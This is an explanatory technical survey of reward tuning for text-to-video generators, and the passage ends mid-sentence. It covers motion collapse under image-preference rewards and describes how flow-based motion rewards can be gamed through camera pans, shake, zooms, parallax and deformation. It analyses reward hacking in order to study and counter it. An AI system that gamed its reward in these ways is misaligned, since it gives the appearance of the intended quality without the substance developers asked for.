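# Explicit motion rewards for video generators and how they get gamed

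## How video generators are tuned with rewards, and why a motion reward is added

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers first train it on large collections of captioned video, then tune it towards narrower goals, such as making clips that people find attractive or that follow the prompt closely. Much of this tuning now relies on a reward, a number that a program computes from a finished clip. Training adjusts the generator to raise that number. A motion reward is intended to rise with the amount or quality of the clip's motion. Developers add it because generators tuned only for looks and prompt-following often drift towards clips in which almost nothing moves.

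### From noise to a clip

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the video rather than on its pixels. In the usual design, described in *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an encoder compresses video in space and time into an array of numbers called the latent. A transformer learns to remove noise from latents, guided by the text prompt, and a decoder turns the clean latent back into frames. LongCat-Video, a generator from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the encoder from the open model Wan2.1. Each latent position covers 4 frames and a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, according to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025).

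To train the transformer, developers take a clean latent x, draw random noise ε of the same shape and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, with t running from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise).

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity ε − x, which is the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a video, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity, with a new prediction at each point, until t reaches 0. For example, if a single latent number has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3, so subtracting half the velocity from 0.5 gives back 2. Real samplers need more steps, often 20 to 50, because many different videos could have produced the same noisy mixture and the network can only predict their average direction. These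 models are called flow-matching models. Diffusion models, which are closely related, also remove noise step by step.

### How reward tuning works

A round of tuning starts from a batch of prompts. For each prompt the generator produces a group of clips, or rollouts, and a reward model scores every one of them. Training then uses the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the others in its group. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, give the standard form for rollout i with reward r_i:

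A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four clips for one prompt score 4, 5, 6 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update makes clips like the fourth more likely and clips like the first two less likely.

Only score differences within the group count here, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a negligible difference into a full-sized update. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list this among the causes of failure in visual generators. So if the stillest clip in each group scores even slightly above the others, each round will push the generator towards stillness.

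Developers usually combine several rewards. LongCat-Video's training computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds the advantages using fixed weights, so a motion reward adds one more term to the sum. With both weights set to 1, a nearly still clip with an appearance advantage of +1.6 and a motion advantage of −1.2 would total +0.4, and training would still favor it.

Three families of methods turn these scores into changes of the network:

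- **GRPO-style policy gradients** (GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that comes from language models) raise the probability of the sampling steps that led to high-scoring clips. Ordinary flow sampling is deterministic and offers no such probabilities, so these methods inject random noise into some or all of the steps.
- **Reward-weighted velocity regression** needs only the finished clip. It mixes fresh noise into the clip and repeats the original training exercise with the score as a weight, so that good clips pull the predicted velocity towards themselves and bad ones push it away.
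- **Backpropagation through a differentiable reward** calculates directly how each parameter of the generator would have to change for the score to rise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ReFL, DRaFT-K and VADER as examples.

The choice of method affects compute and memory use. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated that one round on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 takes 5.8 GPU-hours with their regression method and 13.5 with a policy-gradient method. Backpropagation uses a lot of memory, so *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) carries the gradient through only the last few denoising steps.

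Backpropagation can also leave a motion reward without effect if that reward isn't differentiable. *FewStepRL* (2026) uses a total reward with four terms. Two of them come from an image-preference model and supply 96% of the sum, and only those two are differentiable. The motion-quality term counts toward the reported score, but the gradient methods get no signal from it.

### Optical flow

A motion reward needs a numerical measure of motion, and many start from optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves from one frame to the next. If a pixel on a ball moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 pixels down, its flow vector is (3, 4), with a magnitude of √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. If the ball covers 10 pixels of a 100-pixel frame and everything else stands still, the average magnitude is (10 × 5 + 90 × 0) / 100 = 0.5 pixels. Averaging this value over all pairs of successive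 frames gives one number for the clip.

The flow has to be estimated, because a video file does not record where each point moved. The usual estimator in this field is RAFT, a neural network that Zachary Teed and Jia Deng introduced in 2020. It compares the visual features around the pixels of two frames and refines its estimate over several passes.

The most common measure of motion, VBench's dynamic degree, also uses RAFT. VBench is a benchmark suite that scores generated videos on separate dimensions, and dynamic degree is the share of clips whose fastest-moving pixels exceed a set speed in enough frame pairs. A dynamic degree of 50 means that half the clips count as moving, regardless of how well they move.

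### Motion collapse

Reward hacking means raising a reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the proxy reward, which training can compute, but lower on the true objective, which developers care about. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their survey lists motionless clips among the known results of reward hacking in visual generators.

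The clearest demonstration comes from Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*. They tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on a single reward, HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences between images. Since HPSv3 rates images and not videos, they applied it frame by frame and averaged the top 30% of the frame scores. Training drew on 19,700 prompts with eight rollouts each. The researchers then measured HPSv3 and dynamic degree on 300 separate prompts, for three training methods:

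| Model | Type of method | HPSv3 | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-1.3B, untuned | none | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | policy gradient | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | velocity regression | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | velocity regression | 8.10 | 4.86 |

Nearly half the clips counted as moving before tuning, but only about one in twenty did after tuning with FlowAWR. Fu and colleagues use the term "motion collapse" for this combination of rising rewards and declining motion. The method that raised the reward most also lost the most motion, but the losses were not proportional to the gains. Flash-GRPO lowered dynamic degree by 20 points while raising HPSv3 by only 0.41. Checking quality with a separate model of human preferences would not have revealed the problem. VisionReward, which was not used in training, scored the FlowAWR clips at 5.11, compared with 1.26 for the untuned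 model's clips.

A still clip scores well on a frame-based reward because the reward has no term linking one frame to the next. One sharp, well-composed frame repeated 81 times earns that frame's full score, while motion earns nothing extra and introduces blur, deformation and awkward in-between poses that lower the score. The top-30% rule should soften this penalty, since only about 24 of the 81 frames need to look good. LongCat-Video's developers introduced the rule partly to keep changes of content over time from lowering the score, but the videos in these runs still lost motion.

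Some of the lost dynamic degree may have been unwanted motion, such as objects wobbling or deforming in the untuned model's clips. But that can hardly explain a fall to 4.86, because the example prompts in *GraftOOD* include some that call for movement, such as a cat running on snow and a boat sailing along the Seine.

Other groups have observed the same thing when training with different rewards. Choi and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on VideoAlign, a reward model that scores a video's visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and dynamic degree fell from 54.17 to 2.78. When they replaced the visual-quality score with HPSv3, dynamic degree ended at 5.56, while the overall VBench score rose from the untuned model's 76.02 to 80.39. An aggregate score can therefore improve while motion disappears. Both reward mixtures included a motion-quality score, so rewarding a learned measure of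 motion evidently doesn't always prevent still videos.

Backpropagating the reward has a similar effect. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) optimized the same generator against a fixed reward model that scores latents directly. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while dynamic degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Imaging quality also fell, from 67.91 to 64.23, so the generator lost motion without producing better images. Motion collapse has now appeared under all three families of training method, so it is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm.

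How a frame-based reward is applied also affects motion. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) compared two ways of using ImageReward, another image-scoring model, in video training. Motion degree was more than 10 percentage points lower when randomly chosen frames were scored than when only the last frame was. The paper attributes this to ImageReward not accounting for continuity between frames, which seems plausible, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

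Rewards for temporal consistency can make matters worse, because a frozen clip is perfectly consistent. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that edit existing videos according to instructions. They compared the original edits with versions in which they had repeated frames or frozen the clip. A standard measure of similarity between neighboring frames rose from 0.869 for the original edits to 1.000 for the frozen ones, while the appearance scores barely changed. Fine-tuning one editing system on a reward that combined appearance and consistency cut its motion by 61%. Human raters, however, chose the original edit over a version that repeated every second frame in 96% of votes.

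The same study also found cases where motion did not collapse. Tuning a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, on the same combined reward increased motion by 19%, although that test covered only eight source videos. Li and colleagues saw no comparable loss of motion when they used the reward only to pick the best of several unmodified outputs. A biased reward does limited damage when it only chooses among ordinary clips, whereas training can make the generator produce clips that it would rarely have produced before.

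### The motion reward as a remedy, and its weakness

The obvious response is to reward motion as well. LongCat-Video's developers report a "static tendency" from hacking of HPSv3 and say that their motion-quality reward counteracts it, though they show sample frames rather than measurements. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds a reward for motion intensity, scored by a vision-language model, to prevent collapse into static clips. *NoisEasier* (2026) optimizes the starting noise of each clip instead of tuning the generator, and includes a motion reward to offset the static bias of image-based rewards.

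Adding a motion reward works better in some setups than in others. When Choi and colleagues added a reward based on RAFT flow to VideoAlign and HPSv3, dynamic degree rose from 5.56 to 75.00, well above the untuned model. Fu and colleagues also added a RAFT-based reward to HPSv3, but it only slowed the decline. The two experiments used different training methods and reward mixtures, so we can't tell from them which difference was decisive. The reward weights are one likely explanation, since the appearance terms dominate the sum when the motion term is too small.

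A larger weight brings a different risk, because average flow can rise without realistic motion. In the ball example, the average was 0.5 pixels because the ball moved 5 pixels in a still frame. The average would be the same if the ball stayed in place and the whole picture slid by half a pixel. Shaking the frame, making a surface texture crawl, or melting a body from one shape into another can also raise it. A generator trained to increase the average may learn to produce any of these more easily than a person walking convincingly across a room.

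The evidence that video generators game motion rewards is uneven. The strongest evidence comes from the few cases where researchers trained a generator on a motion reward and saw an exploit appear in its clips. More often, researchers have measured a weakness in a motion score on existing or deliberately altered videos, which shows that an exploit exists but not that training would find it. In other cases, designers added a safeguard against a failure they never demonstrated.

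## Rewarding the amount of motion with optical flow and dynamic degree

Average flow cannot distinguish a ball crossing a still frame from a whole picture sliding by half a pixel, since both came to 0.5 pixels in the earlier example. Averaging only the fastest 5% of pixels separates them. In the first case those pixels are all on the ball, so the average rises to 5 pixels, while the sliding picture stays at 0.5. VBench's dynamic degree uses this kind of average, and Choi and colleagues built a motion reward from it.

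### How VBench decides whether a clip moves

VBench's designers had noticed that some generators produce static clips even when the prompt describes movement, and that such clips have an unfair advantage on scores for temporal consistency. They added dynamic degree to expose this, as the supplement to *VBench* explains. The exact thresholds appear in the work of Kim, Jo and Kim (2026), in *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation*, who apply the same rule:

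1. Keep frames roughly an eighth of a second apart. The step between kept frames is the frame rate divided by 8, rounded to a whole number and never below 1.
2. Run RAFT on each pair of successive kept frames, which gives a flow magnitude for every pixel.
3. Average the largest 5% of these magnitudes. The result is m, the speed of the fastest part of the picture.
4. Compare m with the threshold τ = 6·min(H, W)/256, where H and W are the height and width of the frame in pixels.
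5. Count the clip as moving if m exceeds τ in at least N/4 pairs, rounded to a whole number, where N is the number of kept frames.

Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that pass. Fu and colleagues used 81-frame clips at 16 frames per second and 480×832 pixels. For a clip in this format, the rule keeps 41 frames, τ is 11.25 pixels, and at least 10 of the 40 pairs must exceed τ. A clip that moves for a quarter of its length and then freezes can therefore pass.

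The prompts describe animals and vehicles doing something, such as a motorcycle turning a corner. To check the score against human judgment, VBench had annotators compare clips from four generators and calculated how often each generator won. The correlation between these win rates and the ones computed from dynamic degree scores was 0.82, the third lowest among the 16 dimensions. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only four generators, all of them early.

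The rule also does not distinguish between causes of flow. *VBench*'s example of a moving clip contains both camera and object motion, and Kim and colleagues warn that abrupt cuts and camera drift can raise flow scores.

### Turning the threshold into a graded reward

A yes-or-no score would often give no signal if used directly as a reward, because training uses only differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. If all eight rollouts fall below the threshold, they all receive 0. This is likely once a generator's motion has collapsed, which is when the reward matters most.

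Choi and colleagues give partial credit instead. Their "dynamic-tracking" reward takes eight pairs of adjacent frames, spread evenly over the clip, and computes m for each pair as VBench does:

R = (1/8) · Σ min(m_k / τ, 1), summed over the pairs k = 1, …, 8.

The reward runs from 0 for a frozen clip to 1 for a clip whose fastest pixels reach the threshold in every sampled pair.

At 480×832 pixels, τ is 11.25 and the fastest 5% consists of 19,968 pixels. Suppose an object fills 3% of the frame and moves 20 pixels between adjacent frames while everything else stands still. The object makes up three fifths of the fastest pixels and the background makes up the rest, so m = (3/5) × 20 = 12. This exceeds τ, so the pair of frames earns the full reward of 1. If the object fills only 1% of the frame and moves at the same speed, m = (1/5) × 20 = 4 and the reward is 4/11.25, or about 0.36. A small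 object can therefore move fast and earn little, while a camera pan that shifts the whole picture by 11.25 pixels per frame earns the full reward.

The cap at 1 removes any incentive to exceed the threshold. For an image-to-video model, the same researchers used a second version of the reward that falls again at high speeds.

The reward also covers only 8 of the 52 transitions between frames in a 53-frame clip, using pairs that start at frames 1, 8, 16, 23, 30, 37, 45 and 52. Because these positions are fixed, a generator could in principle learn to produce motion only at those positions. Nobody has reported this, and choosing the positions at random would prevent it.

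Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, use another graded version of the threshold, as a metric rather than a reward. *WorldArena* is a benchmark for video models that simulate robots, and its score follows an S-shaped curve:

S = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(m/τ − 1)))

Here α sets the steepness, and a clip at the threshold scores 0.5. The curve never fully flattens, so as a reward it would keep rising slightly with speed. The benchmark also uses S to lower the consistency scores of clips that move too little.

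### Frame rate and resolution

The threshold τ is a distance per pair of frames, so the speed it represents depends on the time between them. For frames an eighth of a second apart and 480 pixels high, τ corresponds to 90 pixels per second, or about 19% of the frame's height per second.

Choi and colleagues' reward applies the same τ to adjacent frames of a 15-frame-per-second clip, whereas VBench keeps only every second frame of such a clip. Full reward therefore requires about 169 pixels per second, roughly twice the speed that VBench requires. If a large object moves steadily by 6 pixels per frame, VBench measures 12 pixels and counts the clip as moving, but the reward measures 6 pixels and gives 0.53. Training therefore continues to favor faster motion well after a clip has passed VBench's test. At 24 frames per second, full reward would require 270 pixels per second, so someone who reuses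 the reward on a generator with a different frame rate would have to adjust τ.

The rounding in the first step makes the required speed depend on the clip's frame rate. A 10-frame-per-second clip keeps every frame, while a 12-frame-per-second clip keeps every second one. At a height of 480 pixels, the required speed is 112.5 pixels per second for the first clip and 67.5 for the second.

The frame rate written into the video file also affects the score. The sample code in AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the documentation of a software package that includes the benchmark, saves every clip at 8 frames per second. If someone saved a 16-frame-per-second clip that way, the object moving 6 pixels per frame would fail the test, though it passes at the correct rate. Dynamic degrees from different papers are therefore comparable only if the clips had similar frame rates and the researchers saved them the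 same way.

Resolution causes less trouble because τ is proportional to the shorter side of the frame, so doubling both dimensions doubles both the displacements and the threshold. Aspect ratio does matter, because the 5% is taken from the whole frame area. A square object 96 pixels wide that moves 20 pixels gives m = 16 in a 480×480 frame but only 9.2 in a 480×832 frame. Since τ is 11.25 in both cases, the object passes the threshold only in the square frame.

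### What the reward did to Wan2.1

Choi and colleagues tested the flow reward with their training method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), a form of velocity regression. Each training round drew eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts. The full reward was a weighted sum of VideoAlign's text-alignment score (weight 1.5) and motion-quality score (1.0), two versions of HPSv3 (0.1 each) and the flow reward (0.7).

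They trained and sampled without guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing the network's predictions with and without the prompt. The fairest baseline is therefore the untuned model without guidance, although most users would run that model with guidance.

| Wan2.1-1.3B | Dynamic degree | Moving clips out of 72 | 95% range | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no guidance | 54.17 | 39 | 43–65 | 76.02 |
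| Untuned, with guidance | 65.28 | 47 | 54–75 | 83.10 |
| Tuned on VideoAlign | 2.78 | 2 | 1–10 | 71.04 |
| Tuned on VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 5.56 | 4 | 2–13 | 80.39 |
| Tuned on VideoAlign, HPSv3 and the flow reward | 75.00 | 54 | 64–84 | 84.13 |

The scores are counts out of 72. VBench has 72 prompts for dynamic degree, Choi and colleagues generated one clip per prompt, and each score in the table matches a whole number of clips. According to AISBench, the usual practice is five clips per prompt, which would make 360 clips. With only 72 clips, scores in the middle of the scale have a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The ranges in the table are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts, and they do not cover variation between training runs.

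The collapse and the recovery are far too large to be sampling error. The 20.8-point gain over the untuned model without guidance, which has a standard error of about 7.8 points, is also unlikely to be chance, but the 9.7-point lead over the guided model could easily be chance. A second RVM configuration, with different training data and reward scaling, reached 70.83, or 51 clips, which suggests that the recovery does not depend on one lucky run.

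Much of this success follows from the design, since the reward and the metric use the same estimator, 5% rule and threshold. The overall VBench score offers less independent support than it seems to. According to AISBench, dynamic degree has half the weight of each of the other six quality dimensions, and quality makes up four fifths of the total. One point of dynamic degree therefore adds 0.5/6.5 × 4/5, or about 0.06 points, to the overall score. The rise from 5.56 to 75.00 should alone add about 4.3 points, but the overall score rose by only 3.7. By this calculation, the other dimensions, taken together, got slightly worse when the flow reward was added.

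Temporal flickering, where a higher score means less flicker, was one of the dimensions that got worse relative to the untuned model. It fell from 98.95 without guidance to 97.25 after tuning with the flow reward. The drop looks small only because of the scale. The score comes from the average change in pixel values between successive frames, which rose from about 2.7 to 7.0 on the usual 0–255 range.

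This could mean that surfaces shimmer more, but real motion also changes pixel values. *FVMD* (2024), which proposes a different motion metric, reports that VBench penalized even high-quality videos for flickering when they contained intense movement. To avoid this, VBench uses prompts for static scenes and discards clips that move. AISBench recommends generating 25 clips per prompt so that enough remain, whereas Choi and colleagues generated one. Even with that filter, motion just below the threshold would remain in the sample. The tuned model may just have moved things in scenes that were supposed to be still, which would be a different fault from shimmering. VBench's score for motion smoothness hardly changed, from 98.48 to 98.44, so there is no sign of severe jerkiness.

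Choi and colleagues report no exploit in the clips from this run. They support the result with automatic scores and sample frames rather than human ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a flow reward can prevent motion collapse, but not how much of the new motion is desirable.

### A flow reward that did not stop the loss

Fu and colleagues had less success on the same generator because their RAFT-based reward only slowed the loss of motion. Their published description gives neither the reward's formula nor its weight, so any explanation of the difference is inference.

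The weights are the most plausible explanation. Choi and colleagues appear to have added the raw scores in their main runs, since they mention rescaling the components only for a later experiment. In that case, going from a frozen clip to full flow reward added 0.7 to the total reward. A frozen clip would have needed to score 3.5 points higher on each of the two HPSv3 terms to outweigh that. For comparison, the FlowAWR run that ended at a dynamic degree of 4.86 raised HPSv3 by 3.4 points in total. If Fu and colleagues added a flow reward between 0 and 1 to the raw HPSv3 score with equal weights, one HPSv3 point would have been enough to cancel the full flow reward.

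The form of the reward may also matter. An average over all pixels would barely reward the motion of small objects. An object that fills 1% of the frame and moves 20 pixels adds only 0.2 pixels to the average. A yes-or-no reward would provide no signal once all rollouts were still.

Differences in training method could also contribute. In RVM, a clip two standard deviations above its group's average gets a weight of +2, and one equally far below gets −2. FlowAWR uses exponential weights, which come to roughly +3.5 and −0.9 for the same two clips if rewards are normally distributed. If Fu and colleagues used FlowAWR for this run, training reinforced the best-scoring clips strongly and penalized the worst only weakly, so a strong appearance score could then have dominated more easily.

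Some evidence suggests that the rewards mattered more than the method. With DiffusionNFT, Fu and colleagues ended at a dynamic degree of 14.24 after training on HPSv3 alone, while Choi and colleagues ended at 63.89, apparently with their full reward mixture, including the flow reward. Guidance and clip length also differed, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. VideoAlign's text-alignment score probably didn't preserve the motion, since tuning on VideoAlign alone left only 2 of 72 clips moving. The most direct test would be to vary the weight of the flow term with everything else fixed, but neither team reports doing this.

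### Example videos instead of a motion reward

After their failed run, Fu and colleagues decided to show the generator videos from other systems instead of adding rewards, which would have meant choosing what to measure and how to weigh it. They collected four clips for each of 2,397 prompts, 9,588 in total, from nine systems, including Kling, Seedance, Veo and Sora. In their main setting, one in six groups contains four of these clips and four of the generator's own rollouts, so the clips make up about 8% of the training samples.

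Rollouts and examples enter the same regression but have different targets. For a rollout, the target is the generator's previous prediction, shifted towards or away from the rollout by an amount that depends on its reward. For an example, the shift is always 1, so the previous prediction cancels out and the generator learns to reproduce the example just as in its original training. Since training never scores the examples, a still rollout with a high HPSv3 score cannot outrank them.

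Fu and colleagues filtered the first batch of examples by HPSv3 and filled the gaps with more clips from strong generators, without selecting for motion. The motion presumably recovered because those generators make clips that move. The examples averaged 9.7 on HPSv3, higher than the nearly still clips from FlowAWR. This suggests that clips with motion can score high on HPSv3, and that stillness is just an easier way for a small generator to raise the score.

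| Share of groups with examples | Examples per group of eight | Dynamic degree | HPSv3 | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (FlowAWR) | 0 | 4.86 | 8.10 | 5.11 |
| 1/6 | 2 | 31.41 | 7.60 | 5.34 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 44.41 | 7.32 | 5.08 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 45.72 | 6.94 | 4.76 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 46.76 | 7.13 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 48.68 | 6.68 | 3.97 |

The main setting raised dynamic degree from 4.86 to 44.41, close to the untuned model's 48.61, and kept most of the gain in HPSv3. More examples added little motion and lowered both preference scores. The distribution of examples also mattered. Putting one example in half of the groups took well under half as many example clips as putting four in a third of them, but gave slightly more motion and a higher HPSv3.

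The precision of these figures is hard to judge. Fu and colleagues evaluated on 300 prompts, but 44.41% of 300 is 133.2, so the score cannot be a simple count with one clip per prompt. For 300 independent clips, the standard error would be about 3 points, which is small compared with the main effect but large enough to account for most of the differences among the last four rows.

They also combined the examples with the two other training methods. Dynamic degree rose from 14.24 to 41.12 with DiffusionNFT and from 28.67 to 58.26 with Flash-GRPO. The last figure is the highest in the study, almost 10 points above the untuned model's score. But in one of the Flash-GRPO clips, for a prompt about a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball, the characters deform. Fu and colleagues point out that RAFT registers deformation as flow, which may have inflated the score. That run had no motion reward,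 so the clip shows a weakness in the metric rather than an exploit the model learned by training on it.

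## Camera movement and shake

When a camera pans, every pixel moves, including the walls and the sky. The flow reward that Choi and colleagues used on Wan2.1 therefore gives its maximum score to a pan of 12 pixels per frame at 480×832 pixels, even if nothing in the scene moves. Such a pan covers 624 pixels over a 53-frame clip, which is three quarters of the frame's width.

Camera shake earns the same score as a pan that moves the picture equally far per frame, because the reward uses only the lengths of the flow vectors. If the picture alternately jumps 12 pixels right and 12 pixels left, the net displacement after two frames is zero, but every flow vector is still 12 pixels long. Shake may also be easier to generate, because a pan requires new scenery at the edge of the frame.

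VBench's dynamic degree doesn't detect the fastest shake because, at 15 frames per second, it compares every second frame, and by then the picture is back where it started. But if the picture moves in one direction for two frames before returning, VBench can measure 24 pixels of movement and count the clip as moving.

The loophole follows directly from the reward formula, but nobody seems to have shown a generator learning to exploit it by panning or shaking the camera. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report panning or shake in the clips from their flow-reward runs, and neither team splits the resulting motion into camera and object parts. If Choi and colleagues evaluated their clips at the original frame rate, a shake that reverses every frame cannot explain the recovery in their dynamic degree score. Their background consistency score, which compares the overall content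 of frames, was 96.22 after tuning and 95.14 in the untuned model without guidance, so long pans into new scenery are probably uncommon. Short pans, slow zooms and slower shake remain possible.

### Subtracting the median

Choi and colleagues built a correction into the reward for SkyReels-I2V, a generator that animates a starting image. From m_k, the speed of the fastest 5% of pixels in each frame pair, they subtract the median flow magnitude over the whole frame:

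m_fg = (1/8) · Σ (m_k − median_k), summed over the pairs k = 1, …, 8.

In a pan, all motion magnitudes are about the same, so their difference from the median is close to 0. Sideways shake cancels in the same way. A small object crossing a still background keeps its full credit because the median is 0.

Subtracting the median does not cancel a zoom, because a zoom moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the center. In a 400×640 frame, half of the pixels lie within about 202 pixels of the center, while the farthest 5%, all in the corners, are about 343 pixels away on average. If the picture grows by 3.6% per frame, the median motion is about 7.3 pixels and the average in the corners is about 12.3. The difference is roughly 5 pixels, where the reward's window for this remainder peaks, so the zoom earns nearly the maximum score.

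A steady zoom at that speed would enlarge the picture about sixfold over 53 frames, which would be easy to notice. But the reward would be nearly the same if the picture grew by 3.6% in one frame and shrank back in the next. Rolling the camera back and forth by 2 degrees per frame has a similar effect, since rotation about the center also moves the corners most.

The subtraction also removes motion that the reward should count. Suppose a pan shifts the background 10 pixels to the left while a dog runs 10 pixels to the right. Every magnitude is 10, so subtracting the median leaves 0 for both the dog and the background. If the camera follows the dog, the dog stays in place on the screen while the background moves, and the remainder is again 0. The subtraction can also remove the motion of an object that fills more than half of the frame, because the object's speed becomes the median.

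Subtracting the median flow vector instead of the median magnitude solves the problem with the dog. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), a study of how to restore motion in video generators, uses a metric that subtracts the median vector of the background from the flow and averages what is left inside a mask of the subject. In the example, the running dog would score 20 pixels and the followed dog 10. But zooms become a bigger problem. In a centered zoom, the background vectors point outwards in all directions, so their median is close to zero and subtracting it removes almost nothing.

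In training, the median-subtracted reward had mixed results. The dynamic degree of SkyReels-I2V without guidance rose from 64.63 to 72.36 after tuning with RVM, or from 159 to 178 clips out of 246. That difference is just under two standard errors, so chance could explain it. With the same mixture of rewards, two other velocity-regression methods, DiffusionNFT and RAM, ended at 47.56 and 51.22, below the untuned model.

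Dynamic degree includes camera motion, so it cannot show whether the correction worked. The image-to-video benchmark also has a camera-motion score, which measures whether clips follow camera instructions in the prompt and barely changed under RVM, from 31.32 to 30.93. The score should have dropped more if the generator had started zooming regardless of the prompt, but the test may not be very sensitive because the untuned model already scores so low.

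### Fitting the camera's motion and removing it

A more thorough correction estimates how the camera's movement would shift each pixel. The usual model is a homography, a mapping between two pictures with eight adjustable numbers:

x′ = (a·x + b·y + c) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

y′ = (d·x + e·y + f) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

The displacement from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is the camera part of the flow. Whatever remains after subtracting it from the measured flow is treated as object motion. A homography describes pans, rolls and zooms exactly if the camera stays in one place. If the camera changes position, the homography is exact only for a flat scene.

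Moving objects would distort an ordinary fit, so most systems use RANSAC. RANSAC repeatedly fits the model to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points agree with it, and keeps the fit with the most agreement. The camera-compensated metric in *Frozen by the Mean* first locates the subject with an object detector and excludes it, along with a 16-pixel margin, from the fit. It then tries 512 candidate fits and counts a point as agreeing if it lies within 1 pixel of the prediction.

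A poorly fitted camera model can produce huge displacements away from the points used to fit it, and subtracting them would add motion that isn't in the clip. The metric therefore compares the fitted camera flow with the observed flow. If the fitted flow exceeds twice the observed average plus one pixel, the metric switches to a simpler affine model and then, if necessary, to the median shift. Its developers tested it on synthetic clips, some with only camera motion and some with a moving subject. They used it to compare videos, not to train a generator.

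#### Parallax and large objects

The homography fails when the camera moves past objects at different distances. Suppose the camera slides sideways, shifting a background 20 meters away by 3 pixels and a lamppost 2 meters away by 30. The background covers most of the picture, so RANSAC fits the 3-pixel shift and leaves 27 pixels of apparent motion on the lamppost. If the lamppost fills 3% of a 480×832 frame and the residual is 0 elsewhere, the fastest 5% of pixels average (3/5) × 27 = 16.2 pixels. This exceeds the 11.25-pixel threshold, so the video would earn the full reward from camera movement alone.

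Measuring motion only inside the subject mask excludes the lamppost, but not a person standing still in the foreground. Objects that fill the frame cause the opposite error. RANSAC fits the largest group of pixels that move together, so if a bus covers most of the picture, its motion is mistaken for the camera's and the street behind it appears to move.

Galagain, Poreba and Goulette (2026) faced both problems in *DynEoMT* when they labeled objects in real videos as moving or still. They estimate camera motion from pixels outside the annotated objects, but use all reliable pixels if those outside number fewer than 1,000 or cover less than 8% of the image. They also choose among four motion models, from a plain shift with 2 parameters to a quadratic model with 12. Their method still marked about 9% of object observations as uncertain, and nearly 20% in two of the four datasets. It is reasonable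 to leave doubtful cases unlabeled in training data, but a reward needs a score for every clip, and a generator could learn to produce clips on which the estimate fails.

#### The RECAP-Forcing analysis

*RECAP-Forcing* (Xu, Ding and Tu, 2026) used the homography method to check whether a gain in dynamic degree came from camera movement. Its system helps existing generators make minute-long videos by storing the model's internal record of newly visible content, such as a person entering the scene, and uses no training or reward. It raised the dynamic degree of Self-Forcing, a generator that produces video block by block, from 27.5 to 58.1.

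They ran RAFT on frames about half a second apart, fitted a homography with RANSAC, and averaged the magnitudes of the camera part and the remainder over videos for 128 prompts:

| | Camera flow | Object flow | Sum | Object share of sum | Videos with extreme flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 1.204 | 0.710 | 1.914 | 37% | 37 |
| With RECAP-Forcing | 0.897 | 0.659 | 1.556 | 42% | 24 |

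Camera flow fell by about a quarter and object flow by 7%. The object shares in the table are ratios of the averages. Xu and colleagues also list shares of 0.380 and 0.408, which are probably averages of the individual videos' shares and suggest a smaller change.

Dynamic degree could rise while average flow fell because dynamic degree counts the clips above a threshold, whereas a few extreme clips can dominate an average. Suppose four clips have flows of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 7, and a clip counts as moving if its flow exceeds 1. The average is 1.9 and one clip passes. If the flows change to 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 3.6, the average drops to 1.55 but three clips pass. Xu and colleagues describe the same pattern, with nearly frozen clips starting to move and runaway drift becoming rarer. The standard deviation of flow across videos fell from 2.9 to 1.9. Fewer videos had extreme flow, but "extreme" means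 more than twice each system's own median, so a higher median could have reduced the count just by raising the cutoff.

The analysis makes it unlikely that RECAP-Forcing just added panning everywhere. But it doesn't show what moved in the clips that newly passed the threshold, since the averages cover all videos. Those clips could have gained camera motion while the drifting clips lost more of it. Any parallax would also count as object motion. Human ratings provide some separate support, with participants preferring the motion of RECAP-Forcing to that of plain Self-Forcing in 76.9% of 54 comparisons, counting ties as half.

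### Rewarding a smooth camera path

Another approach leaves the flow alone and penalizes an unsteady camera. An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026), in *VGGRPO*, trained two Wan generators with a reward for smooth camera movement and a second one for consistent 3D geometry. A geometry model estimates the camera's position and orientation in each frame directly from the latent. If v_i is the change in position between frames i and i + 1, the position error is

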